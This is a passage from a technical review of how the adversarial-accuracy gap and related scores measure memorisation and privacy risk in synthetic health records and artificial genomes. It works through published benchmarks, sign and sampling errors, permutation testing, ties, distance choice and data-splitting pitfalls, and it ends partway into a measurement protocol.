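*Creating artificial human genomes using generative neural networks* suggests that such a pair of halves may arise because the model places tight clusters of synthetic genomes at the centres of groups of similar real ones. If two people in a group differ from its average independently and by the same amount, the squared distance between them is about twice the squared distance from either one to the average. A synthetic genome near the average can therefore be the nearest neighbour of many real genomes without copying any of them.

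That explanation treats the pattern as overfitting to several genomes at once. The held-out run tests this, because clusters centred on groups of training genomes should match those genomes better than held-out ones. In Kenneweg and colleagues' results, the clusters matched both sets equally often, so they are probably centred on groups in the population.

High success on both sets would be compatible with copying if the generator had seen both. Anand, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPC*, reused artificial genomes from two older models. The developers of those models had not separated training from test data, so the models had trained on genomes in Anand and colleagues' test set. A model that copied its training data could then match both sets equally well, and subtracting one score from the other would hide the copying. Anand and colleagues also retrained both models on their own training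 split.

### PyHealth's discriminator score

PyHealth, an open-source library for machine learning on health records, provides the gap and a membership attack, both with the usual signs. It also provides a privacy score based on a discriminator, here a classifier that learns to separate training records from synthetic ones. If the classifier's accuracy on records set aside from that exercise is $a$, the score is

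$$1-2\,|0.5-a|.$$

The library's documentation treats a score of 1 as perfect privacy and a score of 0 as none. Synthetic data that the classifier easily distinguishes therefore counts as having poor privacy. Under Yale and colleagues' reading, the same data would count as having good privacy and poor utility.

Two extreme cases show that a high training score is the warning sign. If a generator produces nonsense, the classifier distinguishes its output from real records perfectly and the score is 0, although the output reveals nothing about any patient. If a generator releases its training records unchanged, the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, so its accuracy should be near 0.5 and the score near 1. In PyHealth's source code, the function accepts held-out records but does not use them, so the score cannot distinguish a faithful model from one that copies its training records.

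PyHealth's wording would make sense if a hospital released real records hidden among synthetic ones, because anyone who could tell them apart could pick out the real patients. A release that contains only synthetic records has no real ones to pick out.

The library's own software tests point the same way. In the request to add this code, chufangao (2026), in *Add synthetic-EHR generative evaluation metrics*, describes trying the metrics on an exact copy of the training data, a version with about 15% of the codes changed, and a dataset with no codes in common with the real one. The gap was 1.0 for the copy, 0.1 for the altered version and 0.0 for the unrelated data. The discriminator flagged only the unrelated data. On the exact copy its score was also unstable, because the classifier gave every record the same label and its accuracy depended on the mix of labels in the test portion. (A gap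 of 1.0 is twice what full copying should produce after a random split, so the training and held-out records in that test must already have differed from each other. The tests establish the direction of the scores, not their size.)

Jiang and colleagues use the same formula in their benchmark and call the result a "Privacy/Fidelity Score", but they interpret it as a measure of fidelity, which is the sounder reading. Their results for MedGAN, an older generator of patient records, show how much the label matters. MedGAN scored 0.056, which implies that the classifier was right about 97% of the time. Its gap was 0.0015, well within the reported variation of 0.0069, and the membership attack was right 49.3% of the time, yet PyHealth's wording would imply that MedGAN offers almost no privacy. A generator built on GPT-2, a small language model, had both the highest score of the five, 0.355, and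 the largest gap, 0.0085, though the gaps are all too small to rank with confidence.

### Signs that follow neither order

Kenneweg and colleagues generate synthetic genotypes, records of the genetic variants a person carries, with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. On each of two datasets, they trained four network designs: a convolutional network (CNN), a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a combination of the two, and a transformer. One dataset covers about 10,400 Dutch people with and without the nerve disease ALS, and the other covers 2,504 people from the 1000 Genomes Project (1KG).

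They read AA correctly, with values near 0 as overfitting and values near 1 as underfitting. But they define privacy loss as Train AA minus Test AA, so copying should make it negative. They also print the real-side and synthetic-side halves for every run, and averaging those gives the two accuracies and the gap:

| Data | Model | Test AA | Train AA | Test minus Train | Printed privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
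| ALS | CNN | 0.7075 | 0.7400 | −0.0325 | 0.0325 |
| ALS | MLP | 0.6275 | 0.5025 | +0.1250 | 0.125 |
| ALS | MLP + CNN | 0.7075 | 0.6625 | +0.0450 | 0.0475 |
| ALS | Transformer | 0.7900 | 0.8100 | −0.0200 | 0.02 |
| 1KG | CNN | 0.8775 | 0.8825 | −0.0050 | 0.05 |
| 1KG | MLP | 0.5000 | 0.4950 | +0.0050 | −0.005 |
| 1KG | MLP + CNN | 0.7850 | 0.5625 | +0.2225 | −0.2225 |
| 1KG | Transformer | 0.6325 | 0.5525 | +0.0800 | 0.08 |

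Neither order of subtraction produces the printed column. Train minus Test gives the printed sign in five rows, and Test minus Train in the other three. Absolute values would explain the signs in the ALS rows but not the two negative entries below them. Two entries also differ in size from the recomputed values (0.0475 instead of 0.045, and 0.05 instead of 0.005), possibly because of copying or rounding errors.

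The sign matters most for the combined model on the 1000 Genomes data. Its Test AA is about 0.22 above its Train AA, which is the warning direction and nearly half the gap that full copying would give. The real-side half of the score falls from 0.63 on held-out genomes to 0.385 on training genomes, and the synthetic-side half falls from 0.94 to 0.74. Unequal numbers of training and held-out genomes would not by themselves explain why both halves fall. Adding real genomes to one run gives every genome in it, real or synthetic, closer real neighbours, which raises the real-side half and lowers the synthetic-side half.

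Kenneweg and colleagues say that a privacy loss closer to 0 is better. By that rule the combined model is the worst of the four on the 1000 Genomes data, whichever sign one uses, yet they conclude that it does well on privacy loss and sufficiently protects the training data. They found no synthetic record that exactly matches a real one, but that check would miss a near-copy. Their validation curves showed no overfitting, but that doesn't rule out memorisation. A gap of 0.22 doesn't identify any copied genome and could partly reflect a difference between the two real sets, but it is a reason to investigate the model before calling it private.

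The 1000 Genomes data are public, so copying them would expose little. The ALS data are restricted, so any copying by the MLP matters more. Its Train AA of 0.5025 is close to the ideal 0.5 only because it averages a real-side half of 0.005 and a synthetic-side half of 1.0. On held-out genomes the real-side half is 0.255. A rule that flags a real genome when its nearest neighbour is synthetic would therefore flag 99.5% of the training genomes and 74.5% of the held-out ones, an advantage of 0.25. The reported gap between held-out and training AA is half that, 0.125, because the synthetic-side half is 1.0 in both.

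### Reading a reported pair

Some reports don't make the direction of subtraction clear. *Benchmarking privacy and utility in synthetic tabular cohorts for Alzheimer's disease research* defines privacy loss as the "difference" between the value on the training (or synthetic) data and the value on the held-out data, without specifying which is subtracted from which. Reporting Train AA and Test AA separately would remove the ambiguity.

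Scores based on the share of synthetic records that lie closer to the training set than to the held-out set also differ in whether a high value is good or bad. *Creation begins with understanding* subtracts the share expected by chance and sets negative results to 0, so a higher score means more risk. The software library synthyverse doubles the share closer to the held-out set and caps the result at 1, so a higher score means better privacy. If the training and held-out sets are equal in size and 60% of the synthetic records lie closer to the training set, the first method gives 0.1 and the second gives 0.8.

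The table below assumes training and held-out sets of equal size, drawn at random from one population.

| Score | Full copying | Good fit, no copying | Very poor fit, no copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | Train near 0, Test near 0.5 | both near 0.5 | both near 1 |
| Matching success (1 − AA) | training near 1, held-out near 0.5 | both near 0.5 | both near 0 |
| Share flagged by a membership attack | much higher on training records | about equal, at any level | about equal, at any level |
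| Share of synthetic records closer to the training set | near 100% | about 50% | about 50% on average |
| PyHealth's discriminator score (no held-out records) | near 1 | near 1 | near 0 |

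## What has the gap shown in studies of health records and genomes?

The widest published gaps come from artificial genomes. Generators of health records have mostly had gaps within about 0.03 of zero, where a slight tendency to copy is hard to distinguish from chance.

### Artificial genomes from Estonia

*Creating artificial human genomes using generative neural networks* describes two kinds of generator trained on the DNA of 1,000 people from the Estonian Biobank. The data covered 10,000 SNPs, which are positions where people commonly differ, on chromosome 15. Each person carries two versions of the chromosome, called haplotypes, so the training set held 2,000 sequences. One generator was a GAN, and the other was a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a two-layer network that turns a starting sequence into a new one by repeatedly redrawing its entries from learned probabilities.

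| Genomes compared with the training and held-out sets | Gap |
|---|---|
| Real Estonians from outside the training set | 0.021 |
| GAN | 0.027 |
| RBM, started from training genomes | 0.327 |
| RBM, started from other real genomes | 0.1 |

The real Estonian genomes, which were not derived from the training set, served as a control and had a gap of 0.021. The GAN's gap of 0.027 is therefore hardly evidence of memorisation, whereas the RBM's 0.327 is about two-thirds of what complete copying would produce. Neither model produced an exact copy of a training genome, so a search for identical records would have found no sign of memorisation in the RBM.

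Nearly half of the variants became fixed in the GAN's output, meaning that every synthetic genome had the same letter at a position where real people differ. The GAN's small gap therefore did not come from an excellent fit. Rare variants help distinguish one person from another, so leaving them out may have lowered the gap as well as the realism.

To avoid a very long computation, the team had started the RBM's sampling from training genomes, which made the overfitting worse and accounted for part of the gap. When they started from the genomes of a separate set of real Estonians instead, the gap fell to 0.1, but quality also fell somewhat. The correlation between real and synthetic variant frequencies dropped from 0.95 to 0.92, and the mismatch in how much pairs of genomes differ from each other rose from 26 to 97, though the GAN's was 227. The team measured the gap for both sets because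 the new starting genomes also belonged to real people, and a comparison with the training set alone would miss any traces of them in the output.

They also tried HAPGEN2, an older program that builds new haplotypes by copying stretches of existing ones. Its output matched the real data very well on variant frequencies, correlations between SNPs and population structure, but 747 of its haplotypes were identical to ones in the original dataset. The team generated as many people as the original dataset held, so these copies made up more than a third of the output. Copying a fraction $c$ of the records produces a gap of about $c/2$, so the copies alone would account for a gap of roughly 0.19. The same rule explains why the team found that adding only a few training genomes to a synthetic set barely changed the score. Ten copies among 2,000 would add about 0.0025.

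### A perfect training score with a wide gap

Several of the same researchers later tested newer models. In *Deep convolutional and conditional neural networks for large-scale genomic data generation*, Yelmen, Decelle and colleagues (2023) trained a Wasserstein GAN and an improved RBM on half of the haplotypes from the 1000 Genomes Project, again at 10,000 SNPs, and held out the other half.

They also ran a membership attack that used only the synthetic genomes and the design of the GAN. The attacker trained a new network on the synthetic genomes, used it to rank 5,008 real haplotypes, and flagged the top-ranked ones as training records. Half of the haplotypes were training records, so flagging at random would be right 50% of the time.

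| Generator | Train AA | Gap | Correct flags, top 1% | Correct flags, top 10% | Correct flags, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein GAN | 0.80 | 0.03 | 56% | 55% | 51% |
| RBM | 0.50 | 0.23 | 84% | 70% | 57% |

The gap and the attack both indicate that the RBM exposed more. Train AA alone would have suggested the opposite, because the RBM scored an ideal 0.50. Adding the gap to that score gives a Test AA of 0.73, so the RBM fitted the population rather poorly, and poor fit and copying had cancelled out in Train AA. Yelmen and colleagues used Train AA to choose the RBM's settings and training length, which can favour this kind of cancellation.

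The Wasserstein GAN looked much less safe when the attacker had the network that judged its output during training. In that case, 82% of the attacker's top 1% of flags were correct. The gap is computed from a generator's output, so it can't detect what an attacker could learn from the trained network itself.

The 2023 work mainly aimed to generate much longer sequences, of 65,535 SNPs. Yelmen and colleagues could not get good genomes from half of the data, so they trained on all of it, which left no held-out set for calculating the gap. They found no identical sequences, and Train AA was 0.91 for the Wasserstein GAN and 0.56 for a chain of linked RBMs, but neither check rules out near-copies. Train AA can be close to ideal even when a model has copied some full sequences, as with a variational autoencoder trained on all the data at 10,000 SNPs, which scored 0.48.

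### Six generators on hospital records

The 2022 study *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models* compared five GANs and a simple baseline on data from two US medical centres. One dataset covered 188,743 University of Washington patients, and the other 20,499 Vanderbilt patients with COVID-19. Both had about 2,600 columns. The baseline sampled each column independently from its real distribution, so it could reproduce a whole patient's record only by chance.

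EMR-WGAN, a Wasserstein GAN for medical records, had the highest average gap, though its largest gap was only 0.020. It also had the highest average risk in three simulated attacks, which tried to infer a patient's undisclosed diagnoses, detect membership in the training data, and link synthetic records to named patients. The baseline had the lowest gap and the lowest membership risk.

The ranking from the diagnosis attack correlated only weakly with the rankings from the other three measures. That attack has no held-out control, so a generator can score badly on it just by learning which diagnoses occur together. EMR-WGAN scored highest on most measures of usefulness, and across all the generators, every measure of usefulness correlated negatively with every measure of privacy. EMR-WGAN's poor results on the attacks may therefore reflect realism as well as memorisation.

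The benchmark used three synthetic datasets per generator, too few to test many of the differences for statistical significance. It also included a GAN trained with differential privacy, but at an ε of 10,000. The formal guarantee is meaningless at that level, so the results don't show how stronger protection would affect the gap.

### HALO and the effect of small samples

HALO is a language model that generates a patient's history visit by visit and, within each visit, code by code. In *Synthesize Extremely High-dimensional Longitudinal Electronic Health Records via Hierarchical Autoregressive Language Model*, Theodorou, Xiao and Sun (2023) compared HALO with five other generators, using insurance claims for 929,268 outpatients and the MIMIC-III records of 46,520 inpatients.

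For each gap, the study drew 5,000 records from each of the training, held-out and synthetic sets. It measured closeness by Hamming distance, the number of yes/no entries on which two records differ. Its membership attack used the same distance and flagged the half of the candidates closest to the synthetic data.

| Generator | Outpatient gap | Inpatient gap | Outpatient attack accuracy | Inpatient attack accuracy |
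|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | 0.0104 | 0.0211 | 0.501 | 0.492 |
| HALO-Coarse | 0.0047 | 0.0301 | 0.500 | 0.491 |
| GPT | 0.0045 | 0.0221 | 0.500 | 0.492 |
| LSTM | 0.0178 | 0.0082 | 0.499 | 0.494 |
| EVA | 0.0040 | 0.0018 | 0.498 | 0.493 |
| SynTEG | −0.0002 | −0.0080 | 0.500 | 0.491 |

The ranking of the generators by gap depends on the dataset. The LSTM, an older kind of neural network, had the largest gap for outpatients but only the fourth largest for inpatients. HALO-Coarse, which lacks HALO's component for relating codes within a visit, ranked third for outpatients and first for inpatients. EVA and SynTEG had the two smallest gaps in both datasets, but SynTEG's synthetic inpatients averaged 28 visits each, compared with 1.3 for the real ones, so its small gap doesn't show that it is a good generator. The attack didn't separate the generators either. Its accuracy was the same for HALO-Coarse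 and SynTEG, which had the largest and smallest inpatient gaps.

Theodorou and colleagues report that the risk falls as the dataset grows, citing HALO's smaller gap on the outpatient data. More training data may well reduce memorisation, but their sampling also shrinks the gap. A copy affects the score only if the draw includes both the copy and its original. If each sample holds a fraction $f$ of the full dataset, and the generator copies a fraction $c$ of its training records, the expected gap is no longer $c/2$ but about

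$$\frac{c\,f}{2}.$$

After the test and validation splits, the outpatient training set held about 669,000 records, and the synthetic set was the same size. A sample of 5,000 records is less than 1% of either set, so a generator that copied every training record would have an expected gap below 0.004. The gaps for HALO (0.0104) and the LSTM (0.0178) are larger, so copying individual records can't explain them. On the inpatient data, a sample holds about 15% of the training set, and complete copying would give a gap of about 0.07.

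The membership attack is the better evidence here because it searches the whole synthetic dataset. It would find every exact copy, so an accuracy near 0.5 suggests that no generator copied training records on a large scale. The journal version, *Synthesize high-dimensional longitudinal electronic health records via hierarchical autoregressive language model*, keeps the attack in the main text and moves the gap to the supplement.

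### The 0.03 cut-off

Theodorou and colleagues treat a gap of up to 0.03 as acceptable and conclude that all six generators pass, although HALO-Coarse's gap of 0.0301 slightly exceeds that limit. The 2022 benchmark uses the same limit to call EMR-WGAN's gap of 0.020 acceptable. Both papers credit the limit to Yale and colleagues, and neither gives a reason for it. According to the benchmark's discussion, there is no clear consensus on an acceptable level of privacy risk for synthetic data.

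The amount of copying that a gap of 0.03 represents depends on the sampling:

| Comparison | Share of training records a generator could copy before its expected gap reached 0.03 |
|---|---|
| Complete training and synthetic sets | about 6% |
| 2022 benchmark (samples of about 43%) | about 14% |
| HALO, inpatients (samples of about 15%) | about 40% |
| HALO, outpatients (samples below 1%) | all of them, without reaching 0.03 |

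These figures rest on the same assumptions about copying as the $c/2$ rule. If those assumptions hold, a hospital with a million patients could release its entire training set and still pass a test based on samples of 5,000.

The benchmark's second scale divides the range from 0 to 1 into thirds, and values below 0.333 count as low risk. This scale doesn't suit the gap, which reaches only about 0.5 when a generator copies everything. On it, the Estonian RBM's gap of 0.327 would count as low risk.

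A control made of real records is more informative than a fixed threshold. In the Estonian study, real genomes produced a gap of 0.021 with the same SNPs and the same number of records as the synthetic ones. This baseline helps readers interpret a gap of 0.027 in that study. It also shows that the gap can reach 70% of a 0.03 threshold without a generator copying anything.

### Small gaps in a heart-failure dataset

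Puttanawarut, Fongsrisin and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Survival Data Generation for Heart Failure Prognosis Using Deep Generative Models*, checked for copying because they were preparing synthetic data for public release. They trained five generators on records from a cohort of 12,552 heart-failure patients at a Bangkok hospital. They used Yale's formula and averaged the result over 30 rounds of resampling.

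| Generator | Gap | Membership attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM (diffusion model) | 0.012 | 0.501 |
| TVAE (variational autoencoder) | 0.007 | 0.500 |
| SurvivalGAN | 0 | 0.500 |
| ADSGAN | −0.005 | 0.500 |
| NFlow (normalizing flow) | −0.010 | 0.500 |

A negative gap means that the synthetic records resemble the held-out patients slightly more than the training patients. A generator can't memorise records it wasn't trained on, so values such as −0.010 must come from chance or from a difference between the two real sets. A positive gap of the same size can arise in the same way, so TabDDPM's 0.012 is weak evidence that it copied more than the other four generators. TabDDPM also matched the real distributions most closely.

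NFlow ranked last instead of first in another of the team's tests. Puttanawarut and colleagues trained models on each synthetic dataset to predict real patients' attributes and treated an average accuracy of 0.5 as the safest result. NFlow's 0.47 was the furthest from 0.5, so they judged its privacy protection the weakest. That conclusion is doubtful because an attacker who predicts attributes less accurately has learned less, and 0.5 is not the chance level for an average over many attributes.

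The studies support using the gap to detect heavy dependence on the training data. The RBMs stand out with gaps of 0.23 and 0.327, as does the combined diffusion model in Kenneweg and colleagues' results, at about 0.22. Below about 0.03, the gap has rarely ranked models dependably. The strongest evidence for such a ranking is that EMR-WGAN came last on all four privacy measures in the benchmark. In the HALO comparison, the order changed with the dataset, and in the heart-failure study, the differences between models were no larger than the size of the negative scores.

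### One name for two quantities

Recent papers use the label "NNAA" both for AA itself and for the gap. Puttanawarut and colleagues, for example, use it for AA in their formula and for the gap in their results. A value of 0.01 is reassuring as a gap, but as a Train AA it would mean that the generator had copied nearly everything.

In the TabPFN study, Tugnoli calculates NNAA with Yale's formula for the gap, but the main text describes it as a measure of how distinguishable synthetic and real data are, a description that fits AA better. Tugnoli reports NNAA alongside two measures of fidelity, and it mostly improved with them when the model generated each variable from its direct causes. The data came from artificial causal models and a diabetes simulator, so no patient's privacy was at risk.

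In *SNPgen*, Lampis, Massi and colleagues (2026) generate disease-related SNPs with a diffusion model based on data from 458,724 UK Biobank participants. It is less clear what their NNAA measures. They describe it as a check on whether synthetic samples are systematically closer to training samples than to held-out ones, which suggests the gap. But they say they computed it on training and synthetic individuals, which would give Train AA.

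Lampis and colleagues' other checks are easier to interpret. They found no synthetic genotype identical to a training one, and a membership attack did no better than chance. They also kept relatives, up to the third degree, on the same side of the split. Otherwise a synthetic genome copied from one sibling could lie close to another sibling in the held-out set, which would make the copying harder to detect.

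## How much of a gap can come from chance or from the way the test was set up?

With 1,000 records in each set, chance alone produces a gap of 0.02 or more, in either direction, about one time in five. A badly matched comparison can produce a gap above 0.05 even when the generator has memorised nothing.

### Sampling noise

AA is an average of $2n$ right-or-wrong outcomes. If each were an independent coin toss, AA would have a variance of $1/(8n)$. The gap is the difference between two such averages, so its variance is twice as large and its standard deviation is

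$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{8n}+\frac{1}{8n}}=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}.$$

The standard deviation of the gap is 0.07 for the 50 points in Yale's half-circle example, 0.016 for 1,000 records and 0.007 for 5,000. At 1,000 records, the popular cut-off of 0.03 is only about two standard deviations from zero.

The formula is only a rough guide because the outcomes are dependent. Two records are often each other's nearest neighbour, and the adversary then gets both right if they are of the same kind and both wrong otherwise. Chen (2026), in *Dimension Changes the Scale-Signal Channel in Nearest-Neighbor Two-Sample Testing*, gives the exact variance of such counts under random labelling. For two large groups of equal size, it is roughly the variance for independent outcomes multiplied by $1+m$, where $m$ is the share of records in mutual pairs. When records are single numbers, $m$ is two-thirds, which raises the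 standard deviation at $n = 1{,}000$ from 0.016 to 0.020. Chen proves that for Gaussian data $m$ shrinks towards zero as the numbers of records and columns grow together, so the simple formula is more accurate for wide tables.

Using one synthetic set for both runs removes some of the noise from the gap, because chance variation shared by the two runs partly cancels in the subtraction. At chance level, the adversary labels a given synthetic record correctly in both runs with a probability of about one-third, rather than the one-quarter expected if the runs were independent, because a close synthetic neighbour makes a correct label more likely in both.

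By these figures, HALO's outpatient gap of 0.0104, measured on samples of 5,000, is only about 1.5 standard deviations from zero. Anand and colleagues' model, GPC, generates genomes by linking SNPs through a tree of hidden variables. They judge each half of AA by its closeness to 0.5 and conclude that GPC protects privacy better than older models. On the 1000 Genomes data, however, averaging the halves gives GPC a Train AA of 0.571 and a Test AA of 0.656, a much larger gap of 0.085. With about 1,000 held-out sequences, that is at least four standard deviations from zero. GPC's likelihoods also suggest overfitting, with an average log-likelihood of −203 for training sequences and −265 for held-out ones. On UK Biobank data, the two likelihoods were much closer (−120 and −128) and the gap was about −0.03, which memorisation cannot explain.

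Szatkownik, Decelle and colleagues (2025), in *PRIVET*, show how much the number of records matters. They randomly divided real genetic sequences into a training set, a test set and a mock synthetic set, then overwrote parts of some sequences in the mock set with pieces of similar training sequences. With 1,668 sequences per set, the gap responded clearly to both the number of altered sequences and the amount copied into each. With 66 per set, it was noisy and responded weakly. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.012 for the larger sets and 0.062 for the smaller ones. Copying one record in ten outright should produce a gap of about 0.05, which would be clear in the larger experiment but indistinguishable from chance in the smaller one.

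### What repeated runs capture

Many evaluations repeat the calculation and report the spread. PyHealth, for example, computes the gap five times by default, each time drawing up to 1,000 patients from each dataset, and returns the mean and standard deviation.

The spread reflects only what changes between runs. PyHealth cuts all three sets to the size of the smallest. If the smallest is the hospital's held-out set, with 800 patients, every run uses the same 800, and only the training and synthetic samples vary. If those 800 happen to include unusually many odd cases, all five gaps will be too high by a similar amount, and the spread won't show it.

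Overlap between samples causes a milder version of this problem. Two random samples of 1,000 from a pool of 2,000 share about 500 records. Szatkownik and colleagues attribute the tiny error bands in one of their image experiments to substantial overlap between the random samples. When runs share records, dividing the spread by the square root of the number of runs makes the mean look more precise than it is, because that formula assumes independent measurements.

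The hospital doesn't need to retrain the generator to assess one synthetic file that it plans to release, but to claim that one type of generator copies less than another, it needs to train each type several times. In *SoK*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) ran reconstruction attacks, which guess a person's hidden attributes from the synthetic data and a few known facts, on training and held-out people from the same population. Most of the attacks' success reflected patterns in the population, but two releases that exposed held-out people equally could differ eightfold in how much they memorised. Tugnoli estimates the difference in gaps between versions of TabPFN with the Hodges–Lehmann method, which uses medians and so limits the influence of a few unusual runs.

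### A permutation test

A permutation test avoids the independence assumption by using the data to work out how large a gap chance would produce. Cabaña, Estrada and colleagues (2016), in *Permutation tests in the two-sample problem for functional data*, set out the procedure for Schilling's nearest-neighbour statistic. For the gap, it becomes:

1. Compute the gap with the true training and held-out sets, each of $n$ records.
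2. Pool the $2n$ real records and leave the synthetic records as they are.
3. Pick $n$ of the pooled records at random, call them "training", and call the rest "held-out".
4. Recompute both accuracies and the gap with these false labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 999.
6. Count the shuffled gaps that are at least as large as the true one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

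If 20 of the 999 shuffled gaps reach the true one, the p-value is 0.021.

This test is valid because the hospital chose the training records from the pool at random, so every division of the pool was equally likely. If the generator's output did not depend on which of the pooled records it was trained on, any other division would have given the same synthetic data. The true gap is then one more draw from the shuffled gaps, and it has at most a 5% chance of producing a p-value of 0.05 or less. This holds for any number of records, any distance measure and any pattern of ties.

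The shuffle has to follow the original split. If the hospital assigned whole families to the training or held-out set, it must shuffle families, and if it split each ward separately, it must shuffle within wards. The labels it shuffles must be training and held-out. The usual two-sample test shuffles the labels of real and synthetic records, which tests how well the generator fits the population, not whether it memorised anything.

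Computing time is rarely an obstacle. The slow step is finding the neighbours, but Cabaña and colleagues point out that this needs to be done only once, because relabelling records doesn't change the distances between them. The hospital can store each record's neighbours in order of distance and, after each shuffle, read down the list to the first one with the required label. For a similar statistic, the software for *A Test for Equality of Distributions in High Dimensions* (2010) offers both a permutation test and a quicker binomial approximation that treats the outcomes as independent.

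Meehan and colleagues instead rank synthetic and held-out records together by their distance to the training set and apply the Mann–Whitney test, which detects whether one group tends to rank lower. Copying makes the synthetic records rank low, but poor fit makes them rank high, so a generator with both faults can pass. The permutation test is less affected because every shuffle uses the same synthetic records, with the same faults.

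A small p-value does not prove harmful memorisation. A generator that learns only averages still depends on its training patients, whose averages differ slightly from the population's. With enough records, the test could detect this harmless dependence, so the size of the gap matters as well as the p-value.

### Unequal set sizes

A larger set contains nearer neighbours even without any copying, and balanced accuracy corrects for this only when the generator fits perfectly. Then a larger real set raises accuracy on real records and lowers accuracy on synthetic records by the same amount, so their average stays the same.

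The two changes no longer cancel out when the generator is imperfect. Suppose a hospital has 8,000 training records, 2,000 held-out records and 8,000 synthetic records. The generator has memorised nothing, but it produces only the more common half of the patient types.

| | Real-side half | Synthetic-side half | AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records (8,000) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Held-out records (2,000) | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

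The gap is 0.056, about what copying one record in nine would produce. The error can also be negative. If the generator covers every patient type but half its output is nonsense, the same set sizes give a gap of −0.083, which could hide real copying.

Yale's definition requires sets of equal size, and the simplest way to correct unequal sets is to subsample the larger ones. The *DCR* module in synthyverse, which scores distances to the closest record, cuts the training and synthetic sets to the size of the test set and repeats the calculation until it has used every record. Szatkownik and colleagues instead rescale the distances. In data that vary in $\alpha$ independent directions, making a set four times as large divides the distance to the nearest neighbour by about $4^{1/\alpha}$. That halves the distance when $\alpha$ is 2 but shortens it by only 7% when $\alpha$ is 20. Their correction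 keeps all the records but relies on a fitted model of the smallest distances.

### Ties

Ties arise whenever a category contains several records (*Graph-Based Tests for Two-Sample Comparisons of Categorical Data*, 2012). These ties mean that the graph linking similar records is no longer unique (*Graph-Based Two-Sample Tests for Data with Repeated Observations*, 2017).

Like Yale's formula, PyHealth's code counts every tie as an error by the adversary. Suppose 40% of records have combinations of codes so common that each record has an exact match among both the other real records and the synthetic ones. The adversary scores 0 on these records and about 0.5 on the rest, so even a perfect generator has an AA of 0.3. A reader who expects 0.5 would mistake that Train AA for overfitting. The held-out records have the same ties, so the expected gap is still zero, but the tied records cannot contribute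 to the gap even if the generator copied them.

Pedersen's program in effect counts each tie as half right, which restores the baseline of 0.5. Cabaña and colleagues break ties at random, which gives the same baseline on average but adds a little noise.

### Scaling and the choice of distance

Standardising the columns gives rare features more weight. Anand and colleagues standardise genotypes for this reason, since rare variants are hard to model. If 1% of sequences carry a variant, a mismatch on it adds about 101 to the squared distance, compared with 4 for a variant carried by half of them, so one rare mismatch counts as much as about 25 common ones. If a generator copied a person's common variants but got a few rare ones wrong, the test could miss the copying with standardised columns but detect it without standardisation.

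Hamming distance has a different weakness. It counts the fields that differ but ignores the size of each difference, so ages of 68 and 20 are equally far from 67 (*An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation*, 2026). If a generator shifted every lab value slightly, its records would differ from their originals in nearly every field, and Hamming distance would rate them as far apart.

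If the generator has learned nothing specific to its training records, random splitting keeps the expected gap at zero for any distance. The choice of distance affects which kinds of copying the gap can detect, so a good result applies only to the distance used, as Szatkownik and colleagues say of their own scores. An evaluator could also cheat, perhaps unintentionally, by trying several distances and reporting the one with the smallest gap.

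### High dimension

If two random points are drawn from a standard Gaussian with $d$ columns, the squared distance between them has a mean of $2d$ and a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{2d}$. The spread relative to the mean is $\sqrt{2/d}$, which is 71% with 4 columns, 14% with 100 and 1.4% with 10,000. Real columns are correlated, so relative distances vary more in practice, but in wide tables the nearest record may still be hardly any closer than an average one. Near-exact copies still stand out because they are much closer than everything else, but for all other records, trivial differences decide which neighbour is nearest.

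Wide data also produce *hubs*, points that are the nearest neighbours of many others, and *antihubs*, points that are the nearest neighbours of none. In *GICDM*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) explain that the hubs in a Gaussian cloud are the points slightly closer to the centre. Removing them makes the next most central points hubs instead, and collecting more data doesn't get rid of hubs, because they arise from variation in the data's density.

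A small error in the generator's spread can make the two halves of AA differ widely. Chen simulated two groups of 100 Gaussian points with 100 columns, one with 8% more spread than the other. For points in both groups, the nearest neighbour tended to be in the tighter group. The difference between the halves moved by 3.9 standard deviations on average, while their sum, which determines AA, moved by 0.2.

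This offers another explanation for a pattern that Anand and colleagues treat as a privacy risk. For an RBM trained on UK Biobank data, the real-side half was 0.99 and the synthetic-side half was 0.01, so nearly every synthetic genome was closer to a real one than to another synthetic one. They suggest that each synthetic genome could be traced to a particular training individual. But the halves were almost the same, at 1.00 and 0.01, for held-out people who were not in the training data. Synthetic genomes that are more scattered than real ones would produce these figures without copying.

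Kenneweg and colleagues were right to report the halves separately, although they misjudged the sign of the gap. A half that is close to 0 can fall only slightly further when the generator copies training records, so extreme values make the gap less sensitive to copying.

Reducing the number of columns first only partly helps. Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues found in *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) that reduction methods differ in how well they preserve the order of distances. Salvy and colleagues warn that reduction does not remove hubs unless it also discards information.

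### Errors in splitting the data

If one patient's two admissions fall on opposite sides of the split, a copy of the training record will also lie close to the held-out one. Duplicates and close relatives have a similar effect. Suppose a generator copies its whole training set, and a fraction $q$ of the training records have duplicates in the held-out set. The adversary will misclassify those duplicates too, so Test AA and the gap both fall from 0.5 to about $(1-q)/2$. If 20% of the training records have duplicates, the gap is about 0.4.

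Anand and colleagues split their data by person before separating each person's two haplotypes, and in UK Biobank they kept only people with no relatives in the dataset. Szatkownik and colleagues removed exact duplicates before splitting. This is sensible for long genetic sequences but risky for short categorical records, where two different patients may share every value. Deleting one of them would make common profiles look rarer than they are, so a hospital should use patient identifiers to find duplicates.

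Held-out records from another hospital or a later year cause the opposite error, a gap without memorisation. Yale and colleagues require the held-out set to come from the same distribution as the training set. Suppose half of the training patients are surgical and half medical, the generator reproduces that mix perfectly, and the held-out set from a different hospital is 70% surgical. Even if each group's patients are alike at both hospitals, Test AA rises to about 0.52, which creates a gap of 0.02. Differences in coding habits or laboratory equipment could cause a much larger gap, and held-out sets that differ from the training data have misled membership tests of language models in the same way.

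Here, the permutation test will correctly show that the two real sets are not interchangeable, but it cannot show whether the generator or the split is responsible. Comparing the training records directly with the held-out ones, as *TimEHR* does, can reveal the problem.

### A measurement protocol

1. Link records that belong to the same person or family, then split the groups at random before training. Don't use the held-out part to tune the generator.
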